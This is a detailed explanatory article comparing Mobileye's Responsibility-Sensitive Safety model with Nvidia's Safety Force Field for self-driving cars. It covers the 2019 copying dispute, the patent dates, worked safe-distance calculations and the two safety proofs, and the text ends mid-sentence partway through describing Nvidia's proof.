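# Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and Nvidia's Safety Force Field compared

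## The two models and the dispute between Mobileye and Nvidia

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and the Safety Force Field (SFF) are mathematical models of what counts as safe driving for an automated vehicle. Mobileye, a Jerusalem maker of camera-based driver assistance that Intel bought in 2017, published RSS in August 2017. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, announced SFF in March 2019 as part of its software for self-driving cars. Both models use the positions and speeds of the vehicles around a car to determine which movements the car may make. A week after Nvidia's announcement, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, called SFF an inferior copy of RSS. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied the next day that SFF's method was different.

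The dispute conflated who published first, how much the mathematics differs, and which model works better on the road. Dated documents largely settle who published first. Judging the mathematical differences requires comparing the definitions side by side, and judging performance on the road requires experiments.

### What a formal safety model does

The software that decides what an automated car does next, such as keeping its lane, pulling out or slowing down for a lorry ahead, is usually called the planner. Much of that software learns from data, and nobody can tell by inspecting it how it will behave in a new situation. A formal safety model is a separate and much smaller piece of logic that checks the planner's choices. Intel (2019) recommended a "deterministic" layer for this purpose, meaning one that always returns the same answer for the same inputs, and that tests each decision against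 fixed definitions of safe driving. Nvidia gave SFF the same role. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee et al., 2019) describes a layer in the motion planning that works out which actions are acceptable and blocks the others. *Planning Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ng and Fenton, 2019) calls SFF an independent supervisor of the planner.

Suppose the planner proposes moving left into a gap. The safety layer uses measured positions and speeds to compute whether the move would create a conflict with the car coming up behind in that lane. If it would, the layer blocks the move and leaves the planner with safer options, such as braking in its own lane. The layer does not evaluate how comfortable or quick the move would be.

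The alternative is to show safety by counting failures, which requires a great deal of driving. Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, put the human record at one fatality in every million to ten million hours of driving, and give typical targets for automated cars of one in every ten million to a hundred million. To support such a target with 95% confidence, a developer needs about three times the target number of hours without a failure. Even the easiest target in that range therefore requires thirty million hours, which a thousand cars driving day and night would take more than three years to collect. A major software update might well restart the count. A proof about the rules a car follows needs no mileage, but it covers only the rules. If the cameras miss a cyclist, the safety layer will apply the rules correctly to wrong information.

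Neither company promises that its model will prevent every crash. Nistér and colleagues show that absolute safety is impossible using the example of a car on a full motorway, with other vehicles close in front, close behind and on both sides. If the vehicle in front brakes hard while the one behind accelerates, the car in the middle cannot avoid a collision, whatever its software does. They also consider a rule requiring the car always to come to a stop before anyone else can reach it. A car following that rule could not drive at speed on a congested motorway, because nearby vehicles might close in at any moment.

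The remaining guarantee is a conditional proof that no collision occurs if all road users obey the model and its assumptions hold. Nistér and colleagues write that a single car with SFF can guarantee that it does not contribute to an unsafe situation, and that there would be no collisions if everybody in traffic had the same guarantee. Nvidia (2019) made a bolder claim in its press release, advertising "mathematical zero-collisions verifications". It left the condition to the legal notice at the end, which makes "absolute safety" depend on all vehicles using SFF and lists the whole claim among forward-looking statements that may turn out wrong.

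Mobileye's model focuses on blame. Shashua conceded in an October 2017 speech that self-driving cars "cannot avoid accidents due to actions beyond their control", according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Intel and Mobileye Offer Formula to Prove Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*. Mobileye claimed that under RSS, a car in what it called a safe state cannot cause an accident, whatever other drivers do, though it can still be in one.

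### From the RSS paper to Nvidia's announcement

Shashua set out RSS with Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer, and their colleague Shaked Shammah in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which they posted in August 2017. The October speech at the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul began a campaign to make the model an industry standard. Shashua asked companies and governments to agree on rules for deciding who is at fault when human-driven and self-driving cars collide, because existing law assumes that a driver is in control.

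Mobileye's talk of fault led some people to see the Seoul speech as an attempt to avoid liability, according to Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018). Shashua told reporters in 2018 that the model was meant instead to answer basic questions about how an automated car should drive. The same article quotes him as saying that after an accident, a company would only have to show that the car's sensors had made no mistake. The car's actions could then not have caused the crash, and the other driver would be to blame. Mobileye's *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* rejected the charge of dodging liability and presented RSS as a means of holding automated cars to the highest standard of safety. The suspicion had some basis, since a manufacturer that drafts the definition of fault and then builds a car to satisfy it has an interest in where the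 line falls. But Mobileye had published the mathematics for anyone to inspect and was asking regulators to agree on the definitions, which suggests that it was not trying to avoid their scrutiny.

By January 2019, Intel had announced that Valeo, a European parts supplier, would work with it on standards, and that the Chinese company Baidu had demonstrated an open-source implementation of RSS. China ITS, a standards body for the world's largest car market, had approved a proposal to base a safety standard on RSS, and Intel was to chair the working group. A research institute in Arizona had adopted RSS as the basis for its testing a few months earlier. Intel stressed that RSS was technology-neutral and useful to companies that bought nothing from Mobileye. Mobileye and Intel, its owner, wanted the whole industry to settle on their model, so a rival from a company as influential as Nvidia was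 bound to be unwelcome.

According to Mobileye, Nvidia approached it in 2018 about working together on safety and then backed out. Only Mobileye's side of this seems to be public.

Huang presented SFF on 18 March 2019 at Nvidia's GPU Technology Conference in California and called it a "safety cocoon", according to Verdict. Nvidia said in its press release that SFF's calculations run on every frame of sensor data and find actions that never create or worsen an unsafe situation. It contrasted SFF's "one core principle" with "a large set of rules" and claimed that SFF was unique in considering braking and steering together. Shashua later quoted Huang as calling the model "first-of-its-kind", a phrase that does not appear in the press release. VentureBeat's report on the launch noted that the idea was not new and pointed to RSS. It also quoted Danny Shapiro, Nvidia's senior director of automotive,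 as saying that the company had been researching and developing SFF "for years".

### Shashua's charge and Huang's reply

Shashua replied on 25 March in Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019). He began with two older complaints. Mobileye had announced maps built from data collected by customers' cars in its 2016 plans, and Nvidia had followed in 2017. Mobileye had also coined "L2+" for a new grade of driver assistance in 2017, and Nvidia had released an L2+ product in 2019. Shashua presented SFF as the latest example of Nvidia following Mobileye. He wrote that any originality in it was "primarily of the linguistic variety" and listed pairs of corresponding terms from the two models.

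| Mobileye's term in RSS | Nvidia's equivalent, according to Shashua |
|---|---|
| Safe longitudinal distance (along the lane) | "The SFF in One Dimension" |
| Safe lateral distance (across the lane) | "The SFF in Higher Dimensions" |
| Dangerous situation | Unsafe situation |
| Danger threshold | Critical moment |
| Proper response | Safety procedure |
| Response time | Reaction time |

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when a car is too close to another road user both along the lane and across it. The car must then obey a set of limits on acceleration and braking, called the proper response. Nvidia's safety procedure is a manoeuvre that brings a road user to a stop.

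Shashua also wrote that Nvidia had replicated all five of the "common sense" rules in RSS:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car ahead.
2. Leave other cars enough room when moving into their lane.
3. "Right of way is given, not taken."
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent a crash whenever that is possible without bringing about a different one.

The editorial ended with a reminder that Mobileye had obtained intellectual property rights to protect its investment in RSS. Nvidia declined to comment that day, according to Globes' *Shashua* (2019).

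The evidence in the editorial is uneven. "One Dimension" and "Higher Dimensions" are headings in Nvidia's introduction, under which Nistér and colleagues discuss the claimed set, the region of space and time that a road user could occupy while carrying out its safety procedure. Deciding whether that is a safe distance under another name requires comparing the mathematics, not just the terms. The rule about right of way is better evidence. Nistér and colleagues quote the sentence "Right of way is given, not taken", say they believe it is correct, and explain how their system follows it. They do not say whom they are quoting, and their only reference is Nvidia's own mathematical paper. The maxim is common in driving lessons, so the match does not prove borrowing. Still, it would be surprising if people who wrote about safety models in 2019, at a company that had been in talks with Mobileye,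 had not read the RSS paper.

Shashua also complained that he could not find Nvidia's version of the proper response in the SFF paper, apart from one example that he thought too simple to give a useful way of driving. He considered the proper response the heart of any safety model. This complaint fits awkwardly with his charge of copying, because if Nvidia left out the proper response, it did not copy that part. Both complaints can hold if Nvidia copied only the general plan of the model, but that is a weaker charge than "close replica", the phrase Shashua used.

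Huang replied on 26 March at a business conference in Tel Aviv. According to Baumer (2019), in *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO*, Huang said that he respected Shashua, "but he is wrong in this matter". He said both companies wanted safety and used mathematics to keep the car from causing accidents, but their methods differed. He added that safety was such a hard problem that the field should welcome new ideas, "and we should encourage innovation, not try to stop it".

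Huang gave no technical detail in the remarks that Baumer reports, and he did not address the story of the abandoned talks. The technical explanation of the "different method" has to come from Nvidia's engineers. Nistér and colleagues criticise any approach that checks the distances along and across the lane separately and requires at least one of them to be adequate. They write that such an approach cannot let a car edge diagonally into a crowded lane at low speed. They name no one, but the description fits RSS. The appeal to innovation does not rebut the charge of copying, but it does bear on Mobileye's campaign for a common standard, because a standard written around RSS too early could have shut out models that work differently.

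### Patents and priority

Mobileye published first, releasing the RSS paper in August 2017. Nvidia publicly introduced SFF in March 2019 and has not produced an earlier publication. It is less clear when Nvidia's engineers had the idea, and whether they had it before they read about RSS.

The strongest evidence is a patent application that Nvidia filed on 1 February 2019. *Safety Procedure Analysis for Obstacle Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nister, Lee et al., 2019) describes the components of SFF, including claimed sets, safety procedures and a "safety potential" that measures the conflict between two road users. The application is based on three provisional applications, which establish a filing date but are not examined. The earliest dates from 2 February 2018, between five and six months after the RSS paper.

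Mobileye places the talks in 2018 without giving a month. Unless they took place in January, Nvidia made its first filing before they began and is very unlikely to have taken the basic idea from them. However, Nvidia added two more provisional applications in November 2018, and the content of the filings may have changed in between. The five months between Mobileye's public paper and Nvidia's first filing were also ample time for engineers to read the paper and draft a filing in response.

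Nvidia has given a date of 2017 for SFF, which would weaken that suspicion if correct. The March 2019 introduction by Nistér and colleagues lists the full mathematical paper on SFF as "NVIDIA, 2017", but later writers date a technical report with the same title and four authors to 2019. Nvidia may have finished an internal version in 2017 and released it two years later, or the year in the reference list may be a mistake. Even if 2017 is correct, the reference gives no month, and a paper from December 2017 would still be later than RSS. The question remains open, and the earliest date for SFF supported by an outside record is 2 February 2018.

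Mobileye's own filings go back further. *Navigation based on liability constraints* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and Shammah, 2021) claims priority from a provisional application of 16 August 2017, the same month as the RSS paper. It describes a system that tests each planned action against an "accident liability rule" and rejects any that could put the car at fault, which is the idea of RSS in legal terms. The US patent office granted this patent only on 2 November 2021, so it cannot be among the rights that Shashua said Mobileye had obtained by March 2019. He did not say which rights he meant.

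The patent's claims, which define what its owner may forbid others to do, resemble a method described in Nvidia's introduction. Mobileye filed this version in December 2020. It covers a car that projects its own path and another vehicle's path forward in space and time, finds where they intersect, and takes a safety action that satisfies a majority of the constraints computed from three separate sensor systems. Nistér and colleagues had described much the same vote in 2019, in which a car computes the SFF constraints for three redundant perception systems and allows the actions that most of them permit. An applicant may draft new claims years after the first filing, as long as the original text supports them, so Mobileye may have drafted these with SFF in mind. The two companies may also have reached the same engineering solution independently.

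Nvidia also has patents on SFF. It received the first on 3 August 2021, under the same title as the application (Nister, Lee and colleagues, 2021). TREA's *David Nister*, a list of the lead inventor's patents, includes two more with that title, from April 2024 and July 2025. These grants mean that American examiners found specific claims new compared with the earlier work they considered. They do not give Nvidia ownership of the general idea of a formal safety model, nor does Mobileye's patent make every such model a copy of RSS. The companies do not appear to have sued each other over the two models, so no court has had to compare them.

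### How the companies present the models now

Nvidia has largely stopped using the name Safety Force Field (SFF). In March 2025 it brought its work on vehicle safety together in a programme called Halos, which includes chips, an operating system, simulation tools and a laboratory that inspects other companies' products. Kani does not mention SFF in *NVIDIA Launches NVIDIA Halos, a Full-Stack, Comprehensive Safety System for Autonomous Vehicles*. Nor does Nvidia mention it in the safety report it issued the same month, although the report lists the company's contributions to IEEE 2846, an industry standard on the assumptions that models like SFF make about other road users. The report also refers to "an advanced algorithmic safety layer" without describing it, and SFF, or something developed from it, could be part of that layer. The patent of July 2025 suggests that Nvidia still thinks the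 method worth protecting.

Nvidia's style of argument has changed as well. In 2019 it contrasted SFF's mathematical verification with "limited statistics". In a brief on Halos that was online by June 2026, Topan and colleagues give "statistical guarantees" as the core goal and build them from road driving, simulation and data from customers' cars. They still use formal methods to define "Safety Zones", which rest on reachability analysis, a way of computing the future states a vehicle could get into. The zones are used to pick out the obstacles that matter when engineers go through simulation results. This checks recorded behaviour afterwards, whereas SFF was meant to block an action before the car took it. One reason for the shift may be the move to end-to-end driving, in which a single AI model turns sensor data directly into a path. Marco Pavone, who leads Nvidia's research on automated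 vehicles, said at the launch of Halos that such systems rule out the traditional method of designing and verifying a system part by part. A separate layer could still check the finished path, and would arguably be more useful than before.

Mobileye has kept the name RSS, and its page on the model was still online in August 2026. The page lists the five rules, links to the 2019 editorial and notes that China ITS had approved a first standard based on RSS. Much of the text is old, and it still calls IEEE 2846 "forthcoming" although the standard came out in 2022. The page is good evidence that Mobileye stands by the model, but it is not a reliable guide to what RSS does inside the systems the company sells today.

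The rivalry has since moved away from the two safety models. In *Nvidia intensifies efforts to compete with Mobileye* (Globes, April 2025), Ali Kani, the head of Nvidia's automotive business, argues that Nvidia offers carmakers a fuller set of tools and lets them write their own driving software, while carmakers that buy from Mobileye get Mobileye's software. Globes put Nvidia's automotive revenue for 2024 at $1.7 billion, up 55%, and Mobileye's revenue at $1.65 billion, down 20%. The article mentions neither RSS nor SFF.

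## When a situation counts as dangerous

Shashua listed RSS's "dangerous situation" and SFF's "unsafe situation" as two names for the same thing. Both models do start by checking whether the cars could still stop without touching if somebody braked now. But they make different assumptions about the moment before the brakes take hold and treat sideways movement differently.

### Safe distances in RSS

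Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin with one car following another in the same lane. They imagine the worst case that a driver could reasonably expect. The car in front brakes as hard as anyone should. The car behind takes a moment to react and may even be accelerating during that moment, and when it does brake, it brakes only moderately. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is the safe longitudinal distance, d:

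d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

- v is the speed of the car behind, and u the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the response time, the delay before the car behind starts to brake.
- a is the greatest acceleration of the car behind during that delay.
- b is the weakest braking it may then apply.
- B is the hardest braking of the car in front.

The first two terms give the distance the follower covers while responding. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then, and the last is the leader's stopping distance, which reduces the gap the follower needs. If the sum is negative, the safe distance is zero. The computer scientist Ichiro Hasuo interprets b as comfortable braking and B as an emergency stop, so a car that keeps the distance never needs to make an emergency stop. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, also shows that as long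 as b is smaller than B, the gap is smallest either at the start of the manoeuvre or when the follower comes to rest, so the formula can ignore everything in between.

When two cars drive towards each other, the safe distance is the sum of the distances they cover while responding and braking. The paper allows for gentler braking by a car in its correct lane than by one on the wrong side of the road.

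On a bend, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define "ahead" and "beside" by mapping the curved lane onto a straight one and measuring both distances there. The safe lateral distance follows the same reasoning as the longitudinal one. Each car may accelerate sideways towards the other during the response time and must then brake until its sideways speed is zero. The distance has to cover all of this movement, plus a small margin because no car holds a perfectly straight line. Suppose one car moves sideways at 1 m/s towards another that is holding its lane. With a response time of half a second, sideways acceleration of up to 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of at least 0.8 m/s², the cars need about 1.3 m between their sides, plus the margin.

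A situation is dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have no longitudinal gap, but this isn't dangerous while each keeps to its lane. Likewise, a car 100 m behind another in the same lane has no lateral gap, but it doesn't need one because it is far enough behind.

### Claimed sets in SFF

Nistér and colleagues draw a graph with distance along one axis and time along the other. A parked car appears as a vertical band, and a braking car as a curve that becomes vertical when the car stops. Every road user has two such curves. One follows the safety braking schedule, which is the least deceleration required once braking is necessary. The other follows the maximum braking schedule, which is the most deceleration anyone expects. The region between the two curves, widened by the size of the vehicle, is the claimed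 set.

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure danger on the road, lists two further conditions. Every safety procedure must bring the road user to a full stop in finite time, and the claimed set must include a safety margin around the road user.

A situation becomes dangerous when two claimed sets overlap in both space and time, so two cars may pass over the same patch of road at different moments. Two oncoming cars reach this point when their stopping distances add up to the distance between them. A car following another reaches it when the front edge of the follower's set, under the safety schedule, touches the back edge of the leader's set, under maximum braking.

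Steering adds a second dimension of space, so the claimed set becomes a solid shape that extends ahead of the car and lengthens with speed. Its sideways shape depends on the safety procedure. On a motorway, the procedure is to line up with the lane and brake. In a car park, it might be to brake in a straight line or with the steering wheel held still.

### One example in both models

Two cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The response time is 0.5 s and the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s². The follower brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the leader at 8 m/s² or less. Hasuo quotes the same sample values, except for a response time of 0.3 s.

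For RSS the calculation runs as follows:

1. During the response time the follower covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s.
2. Braking from 21 m/s at 4 m/s² takes another 21²/8 = 55.125 m.
3. The leader stops in 20²/16 = 25 m.
4. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 m, or about 40.4 m.

In its pure form, SFF includes no response time. The follower's claimed set reaches 20²/8 = 50 m ahead and the leader's stopping distance is 25 m, so the two sets touch when the cars are 25 m apart.

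The missing 15 m comes entirely from the half-second before the follower brakes. Suppose the leader starts braking now and the follower's brakes engage 0.5 s later. By then the leader has covered 9 m and slowed to 16 m/s, and it needs another 16 m to stop. The follower has covered 10.25 m and sped up to 21 m/s, so it needs 55.125 m. To keep the claimed sets apart, the gap must now be 55.125 − 16 = 39.125 m. It has shrunk by 1.25 m since the leader began braking, so the cars must have started 40.375 m apart, which is the RSS distance. If the two cars drive towards each other, pure SFF needs 100 m and RSS needs 130.75 m, again an extra 15.375 m for each car.

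In one dimension, the models differ mainly in where they account for reaction time. Mobileye includes it in the definition of danger. Nistér and colleagues deliberately left it out, arguing that a standard should constrain when a car starts to brake, which an observer can see. Under their model, a car that reacts in a tenth of a second and one that takes a full second must both be braking by the same point, so the slower one has to send the command earlier. In the example, the quick car needs about 28 m to do this and the slow one 56.5 m.

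SFF's principle is tidy, but it leaves an important quantity, the car's reaction time, to each manufacturer instead of setting it in the standard. An inspector who measures a 30 m gap between the two cars can tell at once that it is too short under RSS with the half-second response time. Under SFF, the inspector would have to know how fast the car reacts, or wait for the lead car to brake.

Nvidia's own software can include the delay. *Safety Force Field Workflow*, Nvidia's guide for developers, describes a setting, off by default, that expands the claimed sets lengthwise and sideways to allow for reaction time and imprecise control. The module in that release, which Nvidia marked for test and development only, ignores obstacles more than 120 m away. That range would cover the 100 m needed in the oncoming example, but not the 131 m needed once the response time is added.

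### Diagonal moves into a crowded lane

When both longitudinal and lateral motion are considered, the definitions can give different results. RSS treats the longitudinal distance as unsafe if the cars could meet lengthwise at some moment, and the lateral distance as unsafe if they could meet sideways at some moment, which need not be the same one. For example, an oncoming car drifting slowly towards the centre line might close the sideways gap in two seconds, although it will have gone past in one. RSS counts this situation as dangerous because both distances are too short, but SFF does not because the claimed sets never overlap.

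On a straight road, if both models use the same limits and response time, any situation that SFF counts as dangerous is also dangerous under RSS. When two claimed sets overlap, the cars can reach each other lengthwise and sideways at once, so both gaps are smaller than RSS requires. SFF's test is more permissive because RSS also counts some situations as dangerous that SFF does not.

Nistér and colleagues at Nvidia give a more practical example. A driver in slow, dense traffic tries to change lanes by turning the nose of the car into a small gap. The front corner is already over the line while the tail is still beside the bonnet of the car behind. They say that requiring separate lengthwise and sideways safe distances rules out this move, because in heavy congestion no driver can get clear lengthwise before being partly in the other car's path.

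The RSS text supports them for an ordinary lane change. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cover vehicles of any shape by taking the worst case over all points of each car. In the crowded lane, the merging car's tail leaves no longitudinal gap and its front corner leaves too little lateral gap, even if no single part of the car is about to hit anything. The situation is therefore dangerous, and the merging car has to stop moving sideways.

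This matters less when the driver has room ahead, because safe distances shrink quickly at low speed. With the limits from the example, two cars moving at 2 m/s need only 2.1 m between them, and two stationary cars need less than 0.4 m. A driver who can roll forward until the rear of their car is that far past the other car's front may then move across. The problem arises when the driver's own lane is blocked or about to end, which is when drivers most need to push in.

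Nvidia's wording does not fit all of RSS, because the RSS paper has other rules for routes that cross or merge. The October 2018 revision says that a car without priority should be able to merge as long as the other car can stop in time, and that this "will be crucial in dense traffic". Under these rules, a car compares how far each vehicle is from the area where the routes overlap. If that comparison is inconclusive, it calculates when each vehicle could reach a shared point and checks that the times do not coincide. This test considers both space and time, much like Nvidia's. These rules can apply where a slip road joins a motorway, but a change between two parallel lanes of the same motorway falls under the stricter rules.

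SFF's advantage in the crowded lane also shrinks once reaction time is included. A car moving at 2 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² stops in half a metre, so in pure SFF another car can edge in just beyond that. Adding a half-second response time, and the acceleration possible during it, extends the claimed set to 2.4 m, which might well be the whole gap in bumper-to-bumper traffic.

### Roads without lanes and hidden road users

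The separation into two directions only works where there is a route to measure along and across. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the usual definitions to a wide roundabout like the one around the Arc de Triomphe, where the lanes are unclear but the routes are not. For a car park, which has no routes, they use complete paths in two dimensions instead.

The distance between two cars there is safe if no path that one could take while braking collides with any path that the other could take while braking. It is also safe in some cases where only one car would have to brake, such as when one car follows another. To limit the possible paths, the paper assumes that a car moves roughly in a circle when its steering wheel is held still. The driver may turn the wheel by a limited amount during the response time, and the car then stays on its circle.

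This is very close to SFF. Nistér and colleagues propose braking with the wheel held still as one of the safety procedures for places without lanes, and it is the default in Nvidia's software. In a car park, it is hard to find a practical difference between the two definitions of danger apart from the response time.

The two models also handle hidden road users in much the same way. A car that assumed a speeding vehicle behind every wall could never pull out of a side street, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let it assume that hidden vehicles keep to a reasonable speed, which depends on the road and on who has priority. The car must approach slowly enough to be safe against any vehicle within that limit. When passing a parked bus, it may assume that nobody will rush out sideways from in front of the bus, but it must still allow for slower movement.

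A harder case is a stationary car hidden by the vehicle in front, which swerves around the stationary car at the last moment. At 30 m/s, with braking at 10 m/s², a driver prepared for this would have to stay 45 m, or 1.5 seconds, behind the vehicle in front. The paper rejects that as impractical because people on motorways often follow much more closely. Instead, the follower may assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance too. If that assumption is false, the follower may hit the stationary car without having broken any rule, and the paper concedes that nobody in the collision is then clearly responsible.

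In Nvidia's introduction, the car is to assume that unseen road users are present at blind corners and behind parked vehicles, wherever they could reasonably be, and moving at reasonable speeds. The safety procedure for inattentive pedestrians can be to run in any direction at full speed, which gives them a large claimed set and makes the car cautious. RSS would let a car pass at normal speed when a pedestrian is waiting on the pavement at a red light, because the car has priority. Nistér and colleagues leave priority out of the collision check and handle it in a separate software layer, so that a misread traffic light cannot disable the collision protection.

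### The choice of braking limits

Neither model sets values for the limits on braking and acceleration, and the distances depend heavily on them. The table repeats the example of two cars at 20 m/s and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | RSS | SFF without reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 40.4 m | 25.0 m |
| Leader brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 16.7 m |
| Leader brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 30.0 m |
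| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m | 8.3 m |
| Follower brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 12.8 m | 0 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 56.5 m | 25.0 m |

The follower's required braking affects the RSS distance most. Raising it from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly halves the distance, but the car then has to brake harder in every emergency, including on a wet road where it may not be able to. Cautious values produce long gaps. The 40.4 m in the example takes two seconds to cover at that speed, and in dense traffic other drivers will keep moving into a gap of that size, so the car has to drop back again each time.

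Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the values. They describe the upper limits as the most that people may reasonably expect of each other, which may be less than a car can physically do. A driver who exceeds them in a dangerous situation becomes responsible for what follows. Nistér and colleagues expect the maximum braking schedule to match what is physically feasible. This is safer because no leader can then stop faster than the follower has allowed for. It also makes the gaps longer, as the third line of the table shows, which partly offsets the shorter gaps that SFF gets by leaving out reaction time.

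### How alike the definitions are

Shashua's strongest evidence is in the first version of the RSS paper, from 2017, which defined a state as safe if a car could carry out a fixed emergency manoeuvre from there without causing an accident. The manoeuvre was to brake as hard as possible and straighten up in the lane, which is almost exactly what a Safety Force Field safety procedure does on a motorway. That version also already accounted for hidden road users by assuming a maximum speed for them.

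The 2017 version of the RSS paper lacks other features that resemble parts of SFF. It had no formula for a safe lateral distance, and treated a situation as critical when one car was in the strip of road the other was driving along and the longitudinal distance was too short. It assumed that both cars braked at the same maximum rate, which would give a safe distance of about 13 m in the example instead of 40 m. It left more complicated road layouts for a longer manuscript. Mobileye added the two braking rates, the lateral formula and the two-dimensional paths at some point before the October 2018 revision, and Nvidia filed its first patent application on SFF in February 2018, so it is much less clear who came up with these features first than it is for the basic idea.

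SFF also measures how bad an overlap is, whereas RSS only classifies a situation as dangerous or not. SFF's safety potential is zero when the two claimed sets don't overlap and rises with the overlap. In one version that Nistér and colleagues suggest, it depends on how long each car would keep moving after first contact. If the cars in the example are 20 m apart instead of 25, the sets first touch after 3.4 s. The follower would need another 1.6 s to stop and would hit the leader at about 6 m/s.

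RSS and SFF define danger differently, though Shashua was close to right about driving within a single lane. Given the same assumptions, the two definitions produce the same distance there to the centimetre, and in a car park they nearly coincide. Between parallel lanes, the difference is more than terminology, because a car can be in a dangerous situation under RSS and free to carry on under SFF.

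## What a car must then do, and what is proved

RSS requires a car in danger to obey the limits of its proper response, while SFF permits any action that does at least as much to keep the cars apart as its safety procedure would. The proper response therefore corresponds to the safety procedure together with this comparison, although Shashua paired it with the safety procedure alone.

### The proper response in RSS

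Take the two cars from the earlier example, both travelling at 20 m/s, with a safe distance of 40.4 m. When the gap falls below that distance, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require the following of the car behind:

1. For the response time of half a second, it may do anything except accelerate by more than 2 m/s².
2. After that, it must brake by at least 4 m/s² until the gap is safe again.
3. If it comes to a stop while the gap is still too short, it must not set off.

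The car in front has only one duty, which is not to brake harder than 8 m/s².

The braking can be very brief. Suppose the leader holds 20 m/s and the follower speeds up to 21 m/s during the half-second. The gap is then 40.1 m, but the safe distance at the higher speed is 46.25 m. Braking at 4 m/s² for a little over a quarter of a second brings the follower just below 20 m/s, and at that speed the gap is long enough again. Oncoming cars must do more, because both must brake to a stop.

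The sideways response follows the same pattern. During the response time, each car may accelerate sideways up to a limit. It must then brake sideways until its sideways speed is zero. After that, it may move away from the other car but not towards it. A car already holding its lane doesn't need to take any action.

In RSS, the required response depends on which of the two distances became too short last, because that violation made the situation dangerous. RSS uses this order to express the rule "do not cut in recklessly" as a calculation. Suppose a car changes lanes 15 m ahead of another, both at 20 m/s. The gap along the road was already too short, but this was harmless while the cars kept to separate lanes. The sideways movement created the danger, so the car changing lanes must stop moving across, and the car behind has no duty to brake yet. If the first car had moved over 45 m ahead,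 the sideways distance would have become too short first. If the gap along the road then shrank below 40.4 m, the car behind would have to brake.

If the other car fails to respond properly, RSS also gives the car behind a duty to evade. The car behind assumes that the offender will carry on as it is. It must then take a manoeuvre, if one exists, that avoids the collision, ends in a safe situation and respects its duties towards everyone else.

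### The comparison of actions in SFF

SFF software projects the claimed sets and finds the point where they first overlap. It then calculates how each combination of steering and acceleration would change the safety potential, the number that measures the overlap. A combination passes if it improves the potential at least as much as the safety procedure would. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference* describes an image of the result that plots steering against acceleration, with safe choices in green and unsafe ones in red. Ng explains in *DRIVE Labs* that SFF then picks the safe choice that disrupts the planned motion least.

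In the example, the claimed sets touch when the cars are 25 m apart. The table shows how far a tenth of a second of each action moves the follower's front edge and the leader's rear edge, measured where each car would come to rest. The edges are calculated with the follower braking at 4 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s².

| Action for 0.1 s | Follower's front edge | Leader's rear edge |
|---|---|---|
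| Hold 20 m/s | 2 m forward | 2 m forward |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | Unchanged | 1 m forward |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 2 m back | Unchanged |

A follower that holds its speed pushes its claimed set 2 m into the leader's. Braking at 4 m/s² prevents that, so the follower must brake at least that hard. For the leader, the hardest permitted braking is the least helpful action, because it leaves the rear edge of the leader's claimed set where it was. Any gentler action moves that edge out of the follower's way and passes the test, so the leader need not brake, although no rule specifically exempts it.

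RSS gets the same result by giving the front and rear cars separate duties. It needs further versions of these duties for oncoming traffic, crossing routes and car parks. This supports Nvidia's contrast between SFF's single principle and RSS's many rules, although SFF also has some of this variety, because an engineer chooses a safety procedure for each kind of road.

In a close cut-in, SFF restricts both cars as soon as their claimed sets overlap. Nistér and colleagues show that the car cutting in makes the situation worse by steering further across and improves it by steering back or accelerating, so it need not brake. The other car must brake and may also steer away, but it may not accelerate or steer towards the car cutting in. Under RSS, the car cutting in must respond first, and the other car must respond only if the first does not. The driver who has been cut off may find SFF's rule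 unfair, but it avoids the delay of waiting to see whether the other car will respond.

### The two proofs

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove their result by induction, dividing a drive into episodes. A stationary car may not set off into a dangerous situation, so the first moment of driving is safe. If the situation never becomes dangerous, there is no collision, because two cars must come closer than the safe distance before they can touch. If it becomes dangerous, the car begins its proper response, and the safe distance leaves room for exactly that response. The episode ends without a crash when the gap is safe again or the car has stopped and must wait. The next episode starts from the same conditions as the first, so the argument repeats for as long as the car drives.

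On a road with several lanes, the proof applies this argument to every pair of cars. An episode can then also end because the cars have stopped approaching each other either lengthwise or sideways. For junctions, the paper says only that it is easy to verify that the proof still holds.

To cover road users hidden from each other, the proof uses a second induction, on the distance between two cars. Cars that are almost touching can see each other. If two cars further apart cannot, the proof assumes that a third car is between them and already responding properly to both, which keeps the outer two from coming into conflict. The paper concludes that no collisions occur if everyone obeys the rules, a result it calls "utopia". The proof considers only views blocked by another road user, not by a wall or a hedge. The limits on the speed of hidden vehicles are presumably meant to cover those cases,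 but the proof does not work them out.

Nvidia's proof has no episodes. It follows the safety potential, P, from moment to moment. If x and y are the states of two cars, meaning their positions, directions and speeds, the chain rule of calculus gives:

dP/dt = (∂P/∂x)(dx/dt) + (∂P/∂y)(dy/dt)

The first term is the first car's contribution to the change in P, and the second term is the other car's. Nister and colleagues set out the argument in the patent application in three steps:

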